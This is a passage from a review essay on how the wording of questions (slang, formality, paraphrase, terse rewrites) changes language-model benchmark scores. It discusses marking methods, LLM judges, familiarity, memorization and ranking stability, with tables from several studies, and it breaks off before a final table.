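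In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) varied the formality, readability, politeness and grammar of queries to language models with a search step. Both the search and the answers got worse, and these systems were more sensitive to the changes than the model alone. Neither larger models nor more advanced search methods consistently helped.

Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, reused the casual and low-readability prompts from *Out of Style* on systems that decide when to search. The casual prompt specifies heavy slang, so a question about the child of a film's director becomes "Yo, quick one — who's the kid of the director", and "film" becomes "flick". The low-readability prompt specifies passive constructions, academic synonyms and excessively formal phrases, so its results measure the effect of very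 stiff formal wording.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B and QwQ-32B on six sets of questions, three of which require the system to combine several facts. Each model worked with three search methods: one that always searches, one that searches when the model's token probabilities show uncertainty (DRAGIN), and one in which the model writes its own search queries as it reasons (Search-o1). Averaging over both models and all three methods gives:

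| Question set | Facts needed | Accuracy on the original | Change with slang | Change with stiff wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | One | 39.9% | +1.3 | +3.8 |
| TriviaQA | One | 67.0% | −2.3 | −4.2 |
| SQuAD, without its passages | One | 26.8% | −3.8 | −4.1 |
| HotpotQA | Several | 38.1% | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Several | 37.2% | −6.8 | 0.0 |
| MuSiQue | Several | 13.6% | −1.7 | −2.6 |

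Slang lowered accuracy in 27 of the 36 combinations of model, method and question set. The main exception was Natural Questions, where slang raised accuracy in four of six combinations. Stiff wording also raised accuracy there, but more than half of that gain came from a single combination, whose score on the original wording varied widely between runs. Even the most accurate system, QwQ-32B with Search-o1, lost between 2.8 and 8.7 points to slang on every question set, an average of 5.0.

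Turning the question into a command ("Name the child of the director...") or a statement ("I want to know who...") made little difference to accuracy. The form of the request seems to matter less than whether it keeps familiar words.

Searching seems to cause only part of the loss, because answers to the slang questions differed from answers to the originals even without it. With no search, the similarity between the two was typically between 0.5 and 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. Always searching lowered the similarity further in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Some of the difference is ordinary variation between runs, since the researchers used a temperature of 0.7, but they don't report how similar the answers were when the same question was repeated.

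BM25, the search method in the main tests, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, so replacing "film" with "flick" could easily make it miss relevant documents. But slang also lowered accuracy with Contriever, which compares meanings. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with DRAGIN and Contriever fell from 37.6% to 23%.

Jang and colleagues also had 12 people rewrite 600 of the questions as if they were asking a chatbot. These versions were much shorter than the machine-written ones, which makes them the best evidence here on terse questions that people wrote themselves. With Search-o1, accuracy changed as follows:

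| Model | 2WikiMultiHopQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0% to 14.2% | 16.8% to 10.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 61.0% to 57.1% | 33.0% to 28.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.0% to 14.6% | 17.0% to 16.0% |

The researchers trace these losses to the search. On multi-step questions, the model's later search queries drifted from the ones it wrote for the original question, and it found the right documents less often. The drift was greater for shorter questions, but the correlations are modest. The correlation between failed searches and lost accuracy has a magnitude of only 0.20, so other causes must account for much of the loss.

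An obvious possible explanation is that some rewrites changed the question's meaning. The rewriters were allowed to lose information as long as the same answer still fit. In the paper's example, the original asks which of two films has the director who was born earlier, so the correct answer is a film. The human version begins "Who was born first", and the natural answer to that is a person. Since answers are marked by checking whether the reply contains the stored answer, a model that correctly names the director could be marked wrong.

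Rewording also affects whether a system searches. For one 32-billion-parameter model, at least one of two human rewrites changed that decision on up to 55% of questions. On SQuAD the rate stayed between 43% and 45% at every temperature from 0 to 1, so random sampling isn't the main cause.

### Formal wording on health questions

Hu and colleagues found that the style of a prepared talk reduced accuracy less than casual speech did. *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations* (Rahman and Lybarger, 2025) found the opposite. The researchers took 350 health questions from Reddit, had GPT-4o rewrite each in eight styles, and gave all the versions to ten open models. GPT-4o then compared each reply with an expert's answer and gave it one of three grades, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

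| Style | Fall in correctness, lowest to highest of ten models |
|---|---|
| Informal | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Layperson | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Formal | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Medical expert | 0.05 to 0.11 |

The models scored between 0.54 and 0.62 on the original questions. If one answer in ten dropped by one step, the score would fall by 0.05.

The two studies' results are consistent once you account for the style of the original text. Reddit posts are already casual, so an informal rewrite changes them least. Benchmark questions are in standard written English, so rewriting them as a prepared talk changes them less than rewriting them as a podcast. In both studies, the models lost the most accuracy on the style furthest from the original, so the results are poor evidence that either formal or casual language is difficult in itself.

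Rahman and Lybarger did not include a neutral-rewrite control, and some of their reworded questions lose a lot of information. In one example, a 364-word post becomes 96 words in the style of an elementary school pupil, and a foot that was severed and reattached becomes a foot that someone "hurt". The expert's answer was to the original post. Human checkers found the meaning fully preserved in 86.7% of a sample of rewrites and partly preserved in another 12.5%.

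The grading is also rough. GPT-4o's marks correlated at 0.36 with those of medical students, whose marks correlated with one another at only 0.47. Random errors should mostly average out over 350 questions, but a systematic error would remain if GPT-4o graded replies to formal questions more strictly.

### A test that found no strong effect

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, tested the effect of formality on ChatInvent, a working assistant at the drug company AstraZeneca that passes requests to specialized chemistry programs and reports the results. They wrote 20 requests and had a language model rewrite each at four levels of formality, which made 100 requests including the originals. Using 70 of these, they found no strong evidence that informal phrasing makes the output worse.

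The test could have missed a moderate effect. The 70 requests, if spread evenly, come to 14 at each level. If 80% of the outputs at each of two levels were satisfactory, the 95% interval for the difference between them would run from about −30 to +30 percentage points. The LLM judge also rated qualities such as completeness and relevance, not factual accuracy. Once ChatInvent has identified which molecule and program a request calls for, the chemistry software does much of the remaining work, so phrasing has fewer chances to affect the result.

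### The results side by side

None of the studies that measured accuracy tested a frontier model released in 2026. In the studies by Jang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, Truong and colleagues, and Rahman and Lybarger, GPT-4o mini was the only closed model asked to answer questions. Their results are therefore a better guide to small open models than to the assistants most people use.

| Register | Task | Models | Effect | Study |
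|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual speech | Multiple choice | Five open, 7–14 billion parameters | −1.6 points on MMLU-Pro, −4.1 on TruthfulQA | Hu and colleagues |
| Casual speech | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | The same five | −5.7 points | Hu and colleagues |
| Prepared talk | Multiple choice | The same five | −1.7 points on MMLU-Pro, −1.2 on TruthfulQA | Hu and colleagues |
| Terse, some small words dropped | All six benchmarks | The same five | Less than 1 point either way | Hu and colleagues |
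| Terse, content compressed | Multiple choice | The same five | −1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, −2.6 on TruthfulQA | Hu and colleagues |
| Terse, content compressed | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | The same five | −26.3 points, partly from changed meaning | Hu and colleagues |
| Many personas | Questions about a story (CoQA) | Ten open, 1–109 billion parameters | 20% relative gap between best and worst quarters | Truong and colleagues |
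| Slang | Factual questions with search | Llama 3.1 8B, QwQ-32B | From −6.8 to +1.3 points, by question set | Jang and colleagues |
| Short human rewrites | Factual questions with search | Llama 3.1 8B, QwQ-32B, GPT-4o mini | −1.0 to −12.4 points with Search-o1 | Jang and colleagues |
| Formal | Health questions | Ten open, 0.6–70 billion parameters | −0.04 to −0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1 | Rahman and Lybarger |
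| Informal | Health questions | The same ten | 0.00 to −0.04 on the same scale | Rahman and Lybarger |
| Four levels of formality | Drug-discovery requests | ChatInvent | No strong effect, in a small test | Granqvist and colleagues |

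## Why a change of wording changes the mark

A lower score on reworded questions can come from the marking, the model or the rewording itself. Chance is not enough to explain it, because answers to different wordings disagree more than repeated answers to the same wording, as Faghih and colleagues found. That leaves four main explanations:

| Explanation | Example | What should happen if it is right |
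|---|---|---|
| The marking misses right answers | The model replies "It's Canberra" and an exact-match rule wants "Canberra" | The loss disappears when a careful person marks the same replies |
| The model favors familiar phrasing | It has read "capital of Australia" far more often than "Australia's seat of national government" | Rewording a question into a more common phrase raises accuracy |
| The model memorized the test question | The benchmark's question and answer are in its training data | Even a rewording into a common phrase lowers accuracy, but new questions lose nothing when reworded |
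| The rewording changed the information | "georgia capital" no longer shows which Georgia is meant | People who see only the new wording go wrong too |

Several of these causes can affect the same experiment. A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which ones did, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that change one cause and hold the others constant.

### Right answers that the marking misses

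Hua and colleagues blame rigid marking for much of the reported sensitivity. Their most striking example is Gemma-2 9B on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. With log-likelihood marking, the model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 templates, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 28 points. When the model wrote out its replies and an LLM judge marked them, the standard deviation was half a point. Guessing would score about 25%, so log-likelihood marking seems to have failed completely on some templates.

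The judge also made the ranking of models more consistent across templates. On ARC-Challenge, the rankings of four open models under two different templates had an average correlation of 0.30 with log-likelihood marking and 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

Log-likelihood marking doesn't use a written reply, so it can't miss a correct answer in one. The drop from 28 points to half a point is therefore a good argument against using this method for chat models, but it doesn't show how often a marker marks a correct reply wrong.

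MATH, a set of competition problems, allows a fairer comparison because both methods marked written replies. A program that recognizes equivalent expressions ranked the models about as consistently across templates as the language-model judge did (0.96 for each). A program can therefore mark as consistently as a language model if it accepts every correct form of the answer.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. On 73% of the questions, all 12 templates led to the same mark. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond. They take this agreement as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But on the other 27% of questions, the mark varied between templates. Rigid marking rules can't explain those differences, because people did the marking, but random variation between repeated runs may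 explain some of them.

Gemma-2's mark changed under at least one template on about seven of the 50 ARC-Challenge questions, but its accuracy hardly moved. These two results are consistent if gains and losses cancelled out. Hua and colleagues varied only the template, so their results don't show how much the marking contributes when someone rewords the question itself.

Rewording can also change the form of a reply without changing the answer in it. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, had eight small open models sort 4,000 news excerpts into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON, a strict data format, and the researchers tried the original instructions and three paraphrases of them. These are the shares of replies that contained usable JSON:

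| Model | Original instructions | Lowest of three paraphrases | Highest of three paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | 30.9% | 97.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 96.0% |

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 still mostly chose the same category, often for more than 90% of the excerpts. A program that read only the JSON would have counted many correct choices as failures and made both models look very sensitive to wording. Replies were limited to 150 tokens, so some may have been cut off before the JSON was complete.

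In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) report the same kind of failure when a request is reworded. They wrote five variants of each of 150 requests and gave them to five compact models. Where the original asked for a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered the variants in conversational prose. Only about 22% of the replies to these variants contained the correct label, and Liu and Meng describe the other 78% as drifting outside the set of possible answers.

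Those two figures add up to 100%, so no share is left for replies that give a valid but wrong label. Either the models never gave such replies, which is hard to believe, or the 78% includes ordinary wrong answers. The result also depends on how many variants kept the instruction to reply with a label, since a model has no reason to give a bare label unless asked. The study is a good warning about exact-match marking, but the 78% is not an estimate of how many right answers such marking misses.

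At least one set of losses has nothing to do with answer format. Hu and colleagues examined 20 failures on casual speech and found no correct answers that the marker had missed because of their form.

### Judges that depend on wording too

An LLM judge removes the problem of rigid rules, but it is also a language model, so the wording of its instructions may also affect the mark. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) took the standard instructions for several judging tasks, wrote four paraphrases of each, and compared the scores that five judge models gave to the same material. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

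| Condition | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same instructions, run five times | 0.89 |
| People working from the reworded instructions | 0.80 |
| Judges of whether an answer is correct, reworded instructions | 0.47 |
| The steadiest of these judges (GPT-OSS 120B) | 0.85 |
| The least steady (Qwen3-VL) | 0.20 |

(The paper's summary has agreement falling to 0.24 overall, but its own results by task average 0.40.)

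These judges scored correctness from 1 to 5. If one wording leads to a 4 and another to a 5, kappa counts that as a full disagreement, although both scores might mean "right". Agreement could therefore be a good deal higher if answers were marked only right or wrong. Agreement on the study's yes-or-no judgments was even lower (0.26 to 0.39), but those concerned matters of taste, such as whether a line of dialogue is interesting.

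The wording of the judge's instructions could also change which model ranked first. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models by the correctness of their answers to SQuAD v2 questions, using five wordings of the same instructions. 43% of the models' positions changed between one wording and another. GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6 Plus anywhere from first to fourth. Each ranking used only 100 answers, so models of similar ability could easily swap places.

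Keeping the judge's instructions fixed limits how much they distort research on question wording. A judge that is too strict with every reply lowers all the scores but has much less effect on the difference between them. However, the judge usually reads the question along with the reply. If it sees the casual question next to one reply and the formal question next to another, the wording can affect the marking as well as the answering. A researcher can avoid this by showing the judge the original question every time, provided the rewording asks the same thing.

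The choice of judge can itself add to the variation in scores. When Hua and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark its own answers on ARC-Challenge, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

Subasic and colleagues suggest asking the judge in five wordings and keeping a score only if more than half of the wordings produce it. On three datasets with human scores, this matched the human scores better than averaging did, with a correlation of 0.63 against 0.54 in the best case. But the rule leaves out items where no score has a majority, and those are probably the hard ones. When the average was used for those items, the method beat plain averaging on only one of the three datasets.

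### Familiar phrasing

Some ways of expressing a fact appear far more often than others in a language model's training data. *Adam's Law* (2026) proposes that models do better when an input uses more frequent wording. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that a model assigns higher probability to more frequent paraphrases. It acknowledges that it does not prove that a more probable question leads to a more accurate answer. That claim rests on the plausible idea that a model works best on text that resembles its training data.

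Hu and colleagues have some evidence against the simple idea that models do worse on questions with improbable wording. They found that a question's surprisal, which is high when the model assigns its tokens low probability, didn't predict whether the model answered correctly. That may be because questions differ in so many other ways. A question about an obscure treaty can be hard but fluently worded, while an easy one may contain an unusual name. A better test would compare a common and a rare wording of the same question.

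The most careful experiment on familiarity, in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026), deals with answer options. The researchers trained their own models to control what the models had read. They trained one model with a billion parameters on English educational web pages, and another on the same kind of text after a language model had translated it into Spanish and back. The two models should have learned much the same facts from differently worded sentences. Under ordinary log-likelihood marking, the model trained on the original text still scored higher, by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy and 4.4 on HellaSwag.

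Their remedy, ParaEval, gives each answer option several phrasings and scores the option by whichever one the model finds most probable. If $a_i^{(0)}$ is the benchmark's own phrasing of option $i$ and $a_i^{(1)}, \dots, a_i^{(k)}$ are paraphrases, the model's answer to question $q$ is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \; \max_{0 \le j \le k} \; \log P\big(a_i^{(j)} \mid q\big).$$

The inner maximum finds the best phrasing of each option, and the outer one picks the option whose best phrasing scores highest. Suppose the question is why Australia built a new capital, and the model's log-likelihoods are these:

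| Option | Benchmark's phrasing | Best paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Neither of the two largest cities would accept the other" (−14.0) | "As a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne" (−9.5) |
| Wrong | "Sydney was too crowded" (−11.0) | "Overcrowding in Sydney" (−10.2) |

Ordinary marking picks the wrong option because its score of −11.0 is higher than the right option's −14.0. ParaEval picks the right option because it compares −9.5 for that option with −10.2 for the wrong one. The model had learned about the compromise but assigned a low probability to the benchmark's wording of it.

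With up to six phrasings per option, the gap between the two English models changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Marking | Trained on original text | Trained on back-translated text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Ordinary | 72.3% | 70.0% | 2.3 points |
| ARC-Easy | ParaEval | 70.4% | 70.3% | 0.1 points |
| HellaSwag | Ordinary | 44.5% | 40.1% | 4.4 points |
| HellaSwag | ParaEval | 41.5% | 42.7% | −1.3 points |

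(The last gap comes from unrounded scores.)

The ARC-Easy result is what the familiarity explanation predicts. The HellaSwag result fits less neatly, because ParaEval reversed the gap. On both benchmarks, ParaEval also lowered the score of the model trained on the original text. Janeiro and colleagues explain that some wrong options had been phrased so awkwardly that the model could dismiss them without knowing the answer. Once every option had a fluent phrasing, the model could no longer do this. The wording of a benchmark can therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it.

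Models trained on English and on Spanish translations of the same pages showed a similar pattern. The largest pair, with 8 billion parameters each, scored 41.2% and 37.8% on MMLU in their own languages. With ParaEval, they scored 42.1% and 41.7%, so most of the Spanish model's apparent lack of knowledge came from how the options were phrased. Small English and Spanish models that wrote their own answers to ARC-Easy questions also scored almost the same, 33.1% and 33.2%.

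Janeiro and colleagues also found that the small English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy rose by about 8 points when they reworded only the right option, using whichever phrasing the model scored highest. They conclude that many errors under ordinary marking are mismatches of phrasing. But the gain is less impressive than it looks, because an option with several chances to score highly will win more often even if the model's scores are unrelated to the right answer. Suppose every phrasing is equally likely to score highest. If the right option has six phrasings and each of three wrong options has one, the right option wins six times out of nine instead of one time in four. ParaEval avoids this bias by giving all the options alternative phrasings.

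Length may also affect the mark, since log-likelihood marking favors short options and the instructions for the paraphrases call for a short version of each one. The models often chose the shorter phrasing, such as "streak test" instead of a description of dragging a mineral across a tile. Short names are usually familiar too, so the results don't show whether length or familiarity matters more.

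ParaEval rewords the answers but not the questions, so it can't measure sensitivity to how questions are worded. It is most relevant to experiments that changed the answer options, like the one that turned Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" into a "ladder of necessities". But Janeiro and colleagues once replaced whole benchmarks, including the questions, with back-translated versions, and they describe the resulting differences as small but clearly visible. Familiarity probably affects how models read questions, but the good evidence for a familiarity effect comes from answer options marked by log-likelihood.

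### Memorized test questions

A model that has memorized a benchmark question may not recognize it in another wording. Navarro Carranza (2025) tested for this in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, using about 300 questions from each part of ARC. One model reworded each question without changing the answer options, and another answered both versions. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B took turns in the two roles.

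| Model answering | Part of ARC | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | Challenge | 75% | 69% |

These losses are large enough to take seriously, but the estimates are imprecise. If 13% of the marks changed in one of these comparisons, a 6-point loss on 300 questions would have a 95% interval of about 2 to 10 points.

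Memorization would produce such losses, but so would each of the other explanations:

- **Marking.** The template could ask for a letter and a short explanation in JSON, with a limit of 32 tokens. That is too little room for one or two sentences of explanation, so a fallback rule probably had to find the letter in many unfinished replies. Navarro Carranza thinks that the rigid format caused some of the errors.
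- **Familiarity.** Small models wrote the new questions, and some of them may have been clumsy.
- **Changed information.** Navarro Carranza read some of the rewordings and found that they had added or left out details, which the automatic checks didn't catch.

The paper acknowledges that it includes no check for contamination, such as a search of the training data for the test questions. Its results support only the claim of brittleness in its title.

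To isolate memorization, researchers have to reword questions that the model can't have seen. Hu and colleagues did this for arithmetic, and most of the drop in score remained. None of the studies covered here did this for plain factual questions, where memorization may matter more because the whole task is to recall the answer.

Memorization and familiarity also predict different results when a question is reworded in more common language. Suppose a benchmark includes the question "Which municipality functions as the Australian seat of government?" and someone rewords it as "What is the capital of Australia?" If the model has memorized the original item, accuracy should not rise and may fall. If the model does better on familiar phrasing, accuracy should rise.

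Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, has figures that come close to this test. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded about 13,000 questions from MMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B then answered all three versions:

| Questions | Original | Reworded by Gemini | Reworded by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (about 13,000) | 78.5% | 77.0% | 79.2% |
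| Mathematics (about 18,500) | 59.7% | 53.8% | 58.2% |

On general knowledge, one set of rewordings lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and the other raised it by 0.7. If Llama had relied heavily on memorized questions, both should have lowered it. This isn't conclusive, because clearer phrasing might have offset the loss from changing memorized wording. Gemini and Claude were also given the correct answers when they reworded the questions, so their versions may contain unintended clues. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that memorized wording had a large effect on Llama's general-knowledge score.

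### Information that the rewording changed

Choi's mathematics results suggest that the quality of the rewording matters. Llama's score fell 5.9 points on Gemini's rewordings and 1.5 points on Claude's. Memorization of the original questions can't explain this difference, since both sets were reworded, although one may stay closer to the originals. Either Gemini's wording was harder for Llama to follow, or Gemini more often dropped or changed something needed for the calculation. People would have to check the rewordings to tell which.

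The same reasoning casts doubt on the ARC losses that Navarro Carranza found, which were 6 to 10 points when 7-billion-parameter models reworded the questions. When stronger models did the rewording, scores on Choi's pool of general-knowledge questions, which includes ARC, changed by at most 1.5 points. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two studies used different prompts and different models to answer the questions. A fair test would be easy to run by giving the same model both sets of rewordings of the same questions.

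Most rewordings both change a question's information and make its phrasing less familiar, so the two effects are hard to separate. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy falls as fewer of the original tokens remain, which either effect could explain. Two of their edits help distinguish them. Deleting some of the small words from a question makes it look odd but removes almost nothing that the reader needs, and it did hardly any harm. Compressing a question into textbook style produces fluent, ordinary English but can drop a detail, and on arithmetic it did the most harm of all the edits. If unfamiliar phrasing were the main problem, deleting small words should have done more harm than compressing the question.

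Their error analysis shows a limit to this argument. In most of the 20 failures on casual wording, the question contained all the facts, but the model connected them wrongly. A person might have connected them correctly. Wording that keeps the information but makes it harder to extract is a fifth possibility, or perhaps a variety of the second.

Comparing models can also help show whether a new wording has lost a necessary detail or is merely unfamiliar. A missing detail should cause every model to fail, whereas unfamiliar wording may affect only some of them. In the persona study by Truong and colleagues, the styles that lowered one model's scores on stories tended to lower the others' too, as lost details would. But models are trained on similar collections of web text, so the same wordings may be unfamiliar to all of them. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than the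 judgment of a person who tries to answer the reworded question and says what is missing.

### What attempted remedies reveal

Each explanation suggests a different fix, so a fix that works is evidence for that explanation. Better marking should help if the marker is at fault. Training a model on many wordings should help if it depends too much on familiar or memorized ones. Neither fix can restore a detail that the rewording removed from the question.

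Choi tried training and tested it on RoParQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that each come in three wordings (the original, a rewording by Gemini and one by Claude). Choi put the options in eight orders and called a wording "perfectly correct" if Llama 3.1 8B chose the right option in all eight. RoParQ includes a question only if one or two of its three wordings were perfectly correct, so the set consists of questions on which Llama was inconsistent.

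Choi then trained three small models to restate a question in their own words, write a paraphrase and check that the same option still fits before answering. To measure consistency, Choi took the model's accuracy on each of the three wordings of a question, computed the standard deviation of the three and averaged this over the questions. The score is

$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\big(\text{average standard deviation}\big),$$

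so a higher score means more consistent answers, and each extra point halves the average spread. Converting the scores back into spreads makes them easier to read:

| Questions | Model | Accuracy before and after | XParaCon before and after | Average spread before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1%, 79.8% | 2.186, 2.629 | 22.0, 16.2 points |
| General knowledge | Mistral 7B | 69.7%, 73.5% | 2.663, 2.854 | 15.8, 13.8 points |
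| General knowledge | Qwen3 4B | 80.2%, 82.1% | 2.848, 2.920 | 13.9, 13.2 points |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8%, 68.5% | 1.924, 2.316 | 26.4, 20.1 points |
| Mathematics | Mistral 7B | 34.4%, 40.5% | 2.728, 2.617 | 15.1, 16.3 points |
| Mathematics | Qwen3 4B | 94.2%, 95.1% | 4.489, 4.856 | 4.5, 3.5 points |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases. Choi concludes that training can make small models as consistent as much larger ones. That holds for Qwen3 4B on mathematics, but on general knowledge the trained Llama 3.1 8B still had a wider spread than the untrained 70-billion-parameter version (16.2 points against 10.7).

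The gains are hard to credit to training because the trained and untrained models were tested with different prompts. The trained models got a prompt with instructions to restate and paraphrase the question before answering, while the untrained models got a plain one. Restating the question may help by itself. Choi doesn't report results for an untrained model with the longer prompt, which would have shown how much it helps.

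The other problem is that Choi selected the questions on which Llama 3.1 8B happened to be inconsistent, so part of its initial inconsistency is due to chance. Almost any change to the model or the prompt would reshuffle its answers and make it look more consistent on those questions. Llama improved by far the most in percentage points. Mistral and Qwen3, which were not used to select the questions, gained 2.0 and 0.7 points of consistency on general knowledge, and those smaller figures are the better estimate of what training and the new prompt achieved together.

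These gains are compatible with the mixed results Hu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues got from training models on reworded questions. Training seems able to make knowledge a little easier for a model to retrieve, which supports a modest role for familiarity, but no study here eliminated the sensitivity to wording.

Rewriting the question before the model answers it takes fewer resources. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) reports in its title that this doubled performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. In the experiment, one of three language models rewrote each question to clarify it, and other models then answered the new version.

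However, the rewriting model received background material on the question and the correct answer. A rewriter who knows that the answer is "Tbilisi" can change "What is the capital of Georgia?" to "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" That is a fair clarification, but it adds information that the original didn't contain, and a rewriter without the answer would have had to guess which Georgia was meant. An LLM judge rated how far each new question gave its answer away, which should catch the obvious cases but is less likely to catch subtler clues, like the word "inland" in a question about Australia's capital. The result therefore shows how much a model can gain when someone who knows the answer improves the question, but not that the original phrasing kept the model from using knowledge it already had.

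Rewriting without such help has achieved much less, whether models paraphrased SimpleQA questions for themselves or turned casual transcripts back into plain English. Hu and colleagues also rewrote the transcripts with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose versions matched the first rewriter's word for word only 4.5% of the time. The losses on GSM8K were nearly the same, at 6.4 points against 6.6, so the failure wasn't specific to one rewriter.

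A rewriter that sees only the casual version can't restore a number or condition missing from it, and may misread an ambiguous sentence. Hu and colleagues therefore advise makers of dictation software not to restructure what people say, and people who dictate to state the facts in order, each in a complete sentence, and end with the question.

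## What wording sensitivity means for benchmark scores

No remedy has removed the effect of wording, so a benchmark score still depends partly on how its questions are worded. How much this matters depends on what people use the score for. Placing a model in the top half of a long table takes less evidence than showing that it beats a close rival by two points or will answer 85% of users' questions correctly.

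### Reliability and validity

People who design exams distinguish reliability from validity. A test is reliable if an equivalent test would give the same score. A use of the score is valid if the score is good evidence for the conclusion someone draws from it. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are reliable but wrong. A thermometer that fluctuates at random can't be usefully accurate, so a score has to be reliable before any use of it can be valid.

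To measure reliability, examiners can write two parallel forms of a test. Each person has the same true score $T$ on both forms, and each form adds its own random error $E$ of the same typical size:

$$X_1 = T + E_1, \qquad X_2 = T + E_2.$$

The correlation between people's scores on the two forms is then

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(E)},$$

which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people.

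When language models take the test, a benchmark and a reworded copy can serve as the two forms. The correlation between scores on the two forms depends heavily on which models are tested. The 34 models in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* averaged between 24% and 87% over six benchmarks, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. If those averages were the true scores and each form added an error of 2 points, reliability would be 0.99. For the five best models, which averaged between 83% and 87%, the same error would give a reliability of only 0.33.

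The correlation also can't show a loss that all the models share. If rewording lowered every model's score by exactly 3 points, the correlation would still be 1, even though strictly parallel forms must have the same average score. This is why Lunardi and colleagues could find both stable rankings and lower scores in the same experiment.

### The case against a single wording

The argument that a single wording isn't enough has three premises:

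1. People read a benchmark score as a forecast of how often a model will answer users' questions correctly.
2. Users phrase their questions differently from the benchmark.
3. Changing the wording changes the results by more than chance.

If all three are true, a score from one wording doesn't support the forecast.

Perhaps few people read a score so literally, since buyers mostly want to know which model is better. Buyers who choose the model with the higher score are still predicting that it will do better on their own questions, which they know differ from those in MMLU. That prediction can be right even if wording has a large effect, provided that rewording lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

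There is limited evidence that users phrase questions differently from benchmarks. Lunardi and colleagues assert that they do but don't measure it, and most of the WhatsApp messages that Eltigani and colleagues coded were well-formed sentences. But about 40% of the queries to the Danish encyclopedia were keywords, which are very unlike benchmark questions. A benchmark score may therefore be a fair predictor of how well a model performs in a chat assistant but a poor predictor of how well it performs in a search box.

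Faghih and colleagues found an effect of wording even after accounting for rigid marking and random variation between repeated answers, which could explain much of the apparent effect. They used LLM judges to mark open-ended replies, and compared five answers to five different wordings with five answers to the same wording. The answers to different wordings were more likely to include a correct one (by 1.1 to 9.7 points) and less likely to all be correct (by 0.5 to 11.3 points). Both differences were significant in 11 of 12 settings.

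The premises don't fully support the conclusion, because gains and losses can cancel. On SimpleQA and TruthfulQA they nearly did, and average accuracy fell by less than a point. A forecast based on a single wording may therefore still be right, but checking it requires testing the wordings users actually write.

### Rankings

One wording is usually enough to rank models whose scores are far apart. Faghih and colleagues ranked all their models twice, once by accuracy on the original wording and once by the share of questions answered correctly in every wording. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.83 to 0.93, depending on the benchmark, so more than nine in ten pairs of models were in the same order in both.

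In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this. They edited the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. A single kind of edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

The 63% includes any change in the order, even a single swap of two adjacent models. With six models, one such swap gives a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94, two separate swaps give 0.89 and three give 0.83. For the three kinds of paraphrase in *Brittlebench*, the average correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89, equivalent to two or three swaps.

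In a longer table, far more models can change places while the correlation stays high. If all 34 models in the study by Lunardi and colleagues swapped ranks with a neighbor, every position in the table would change, but the correlation would still be 0.99 by Spearman's formula and 0.94 by Kendall's. Researchers could therefore describe the same data as showing either stable rankings or frequent reversals.

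The 63% also includes edits that have little to do with how people phrase questions. One edit, which added five quotation marks at the start and end of the text, lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%. This was the largest average loss on these benchmarks when the prompt contained no solved examples. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the rankings most, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

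Paraphrasing had much milder effects. These are the open models' average scores over the six benchmarks:

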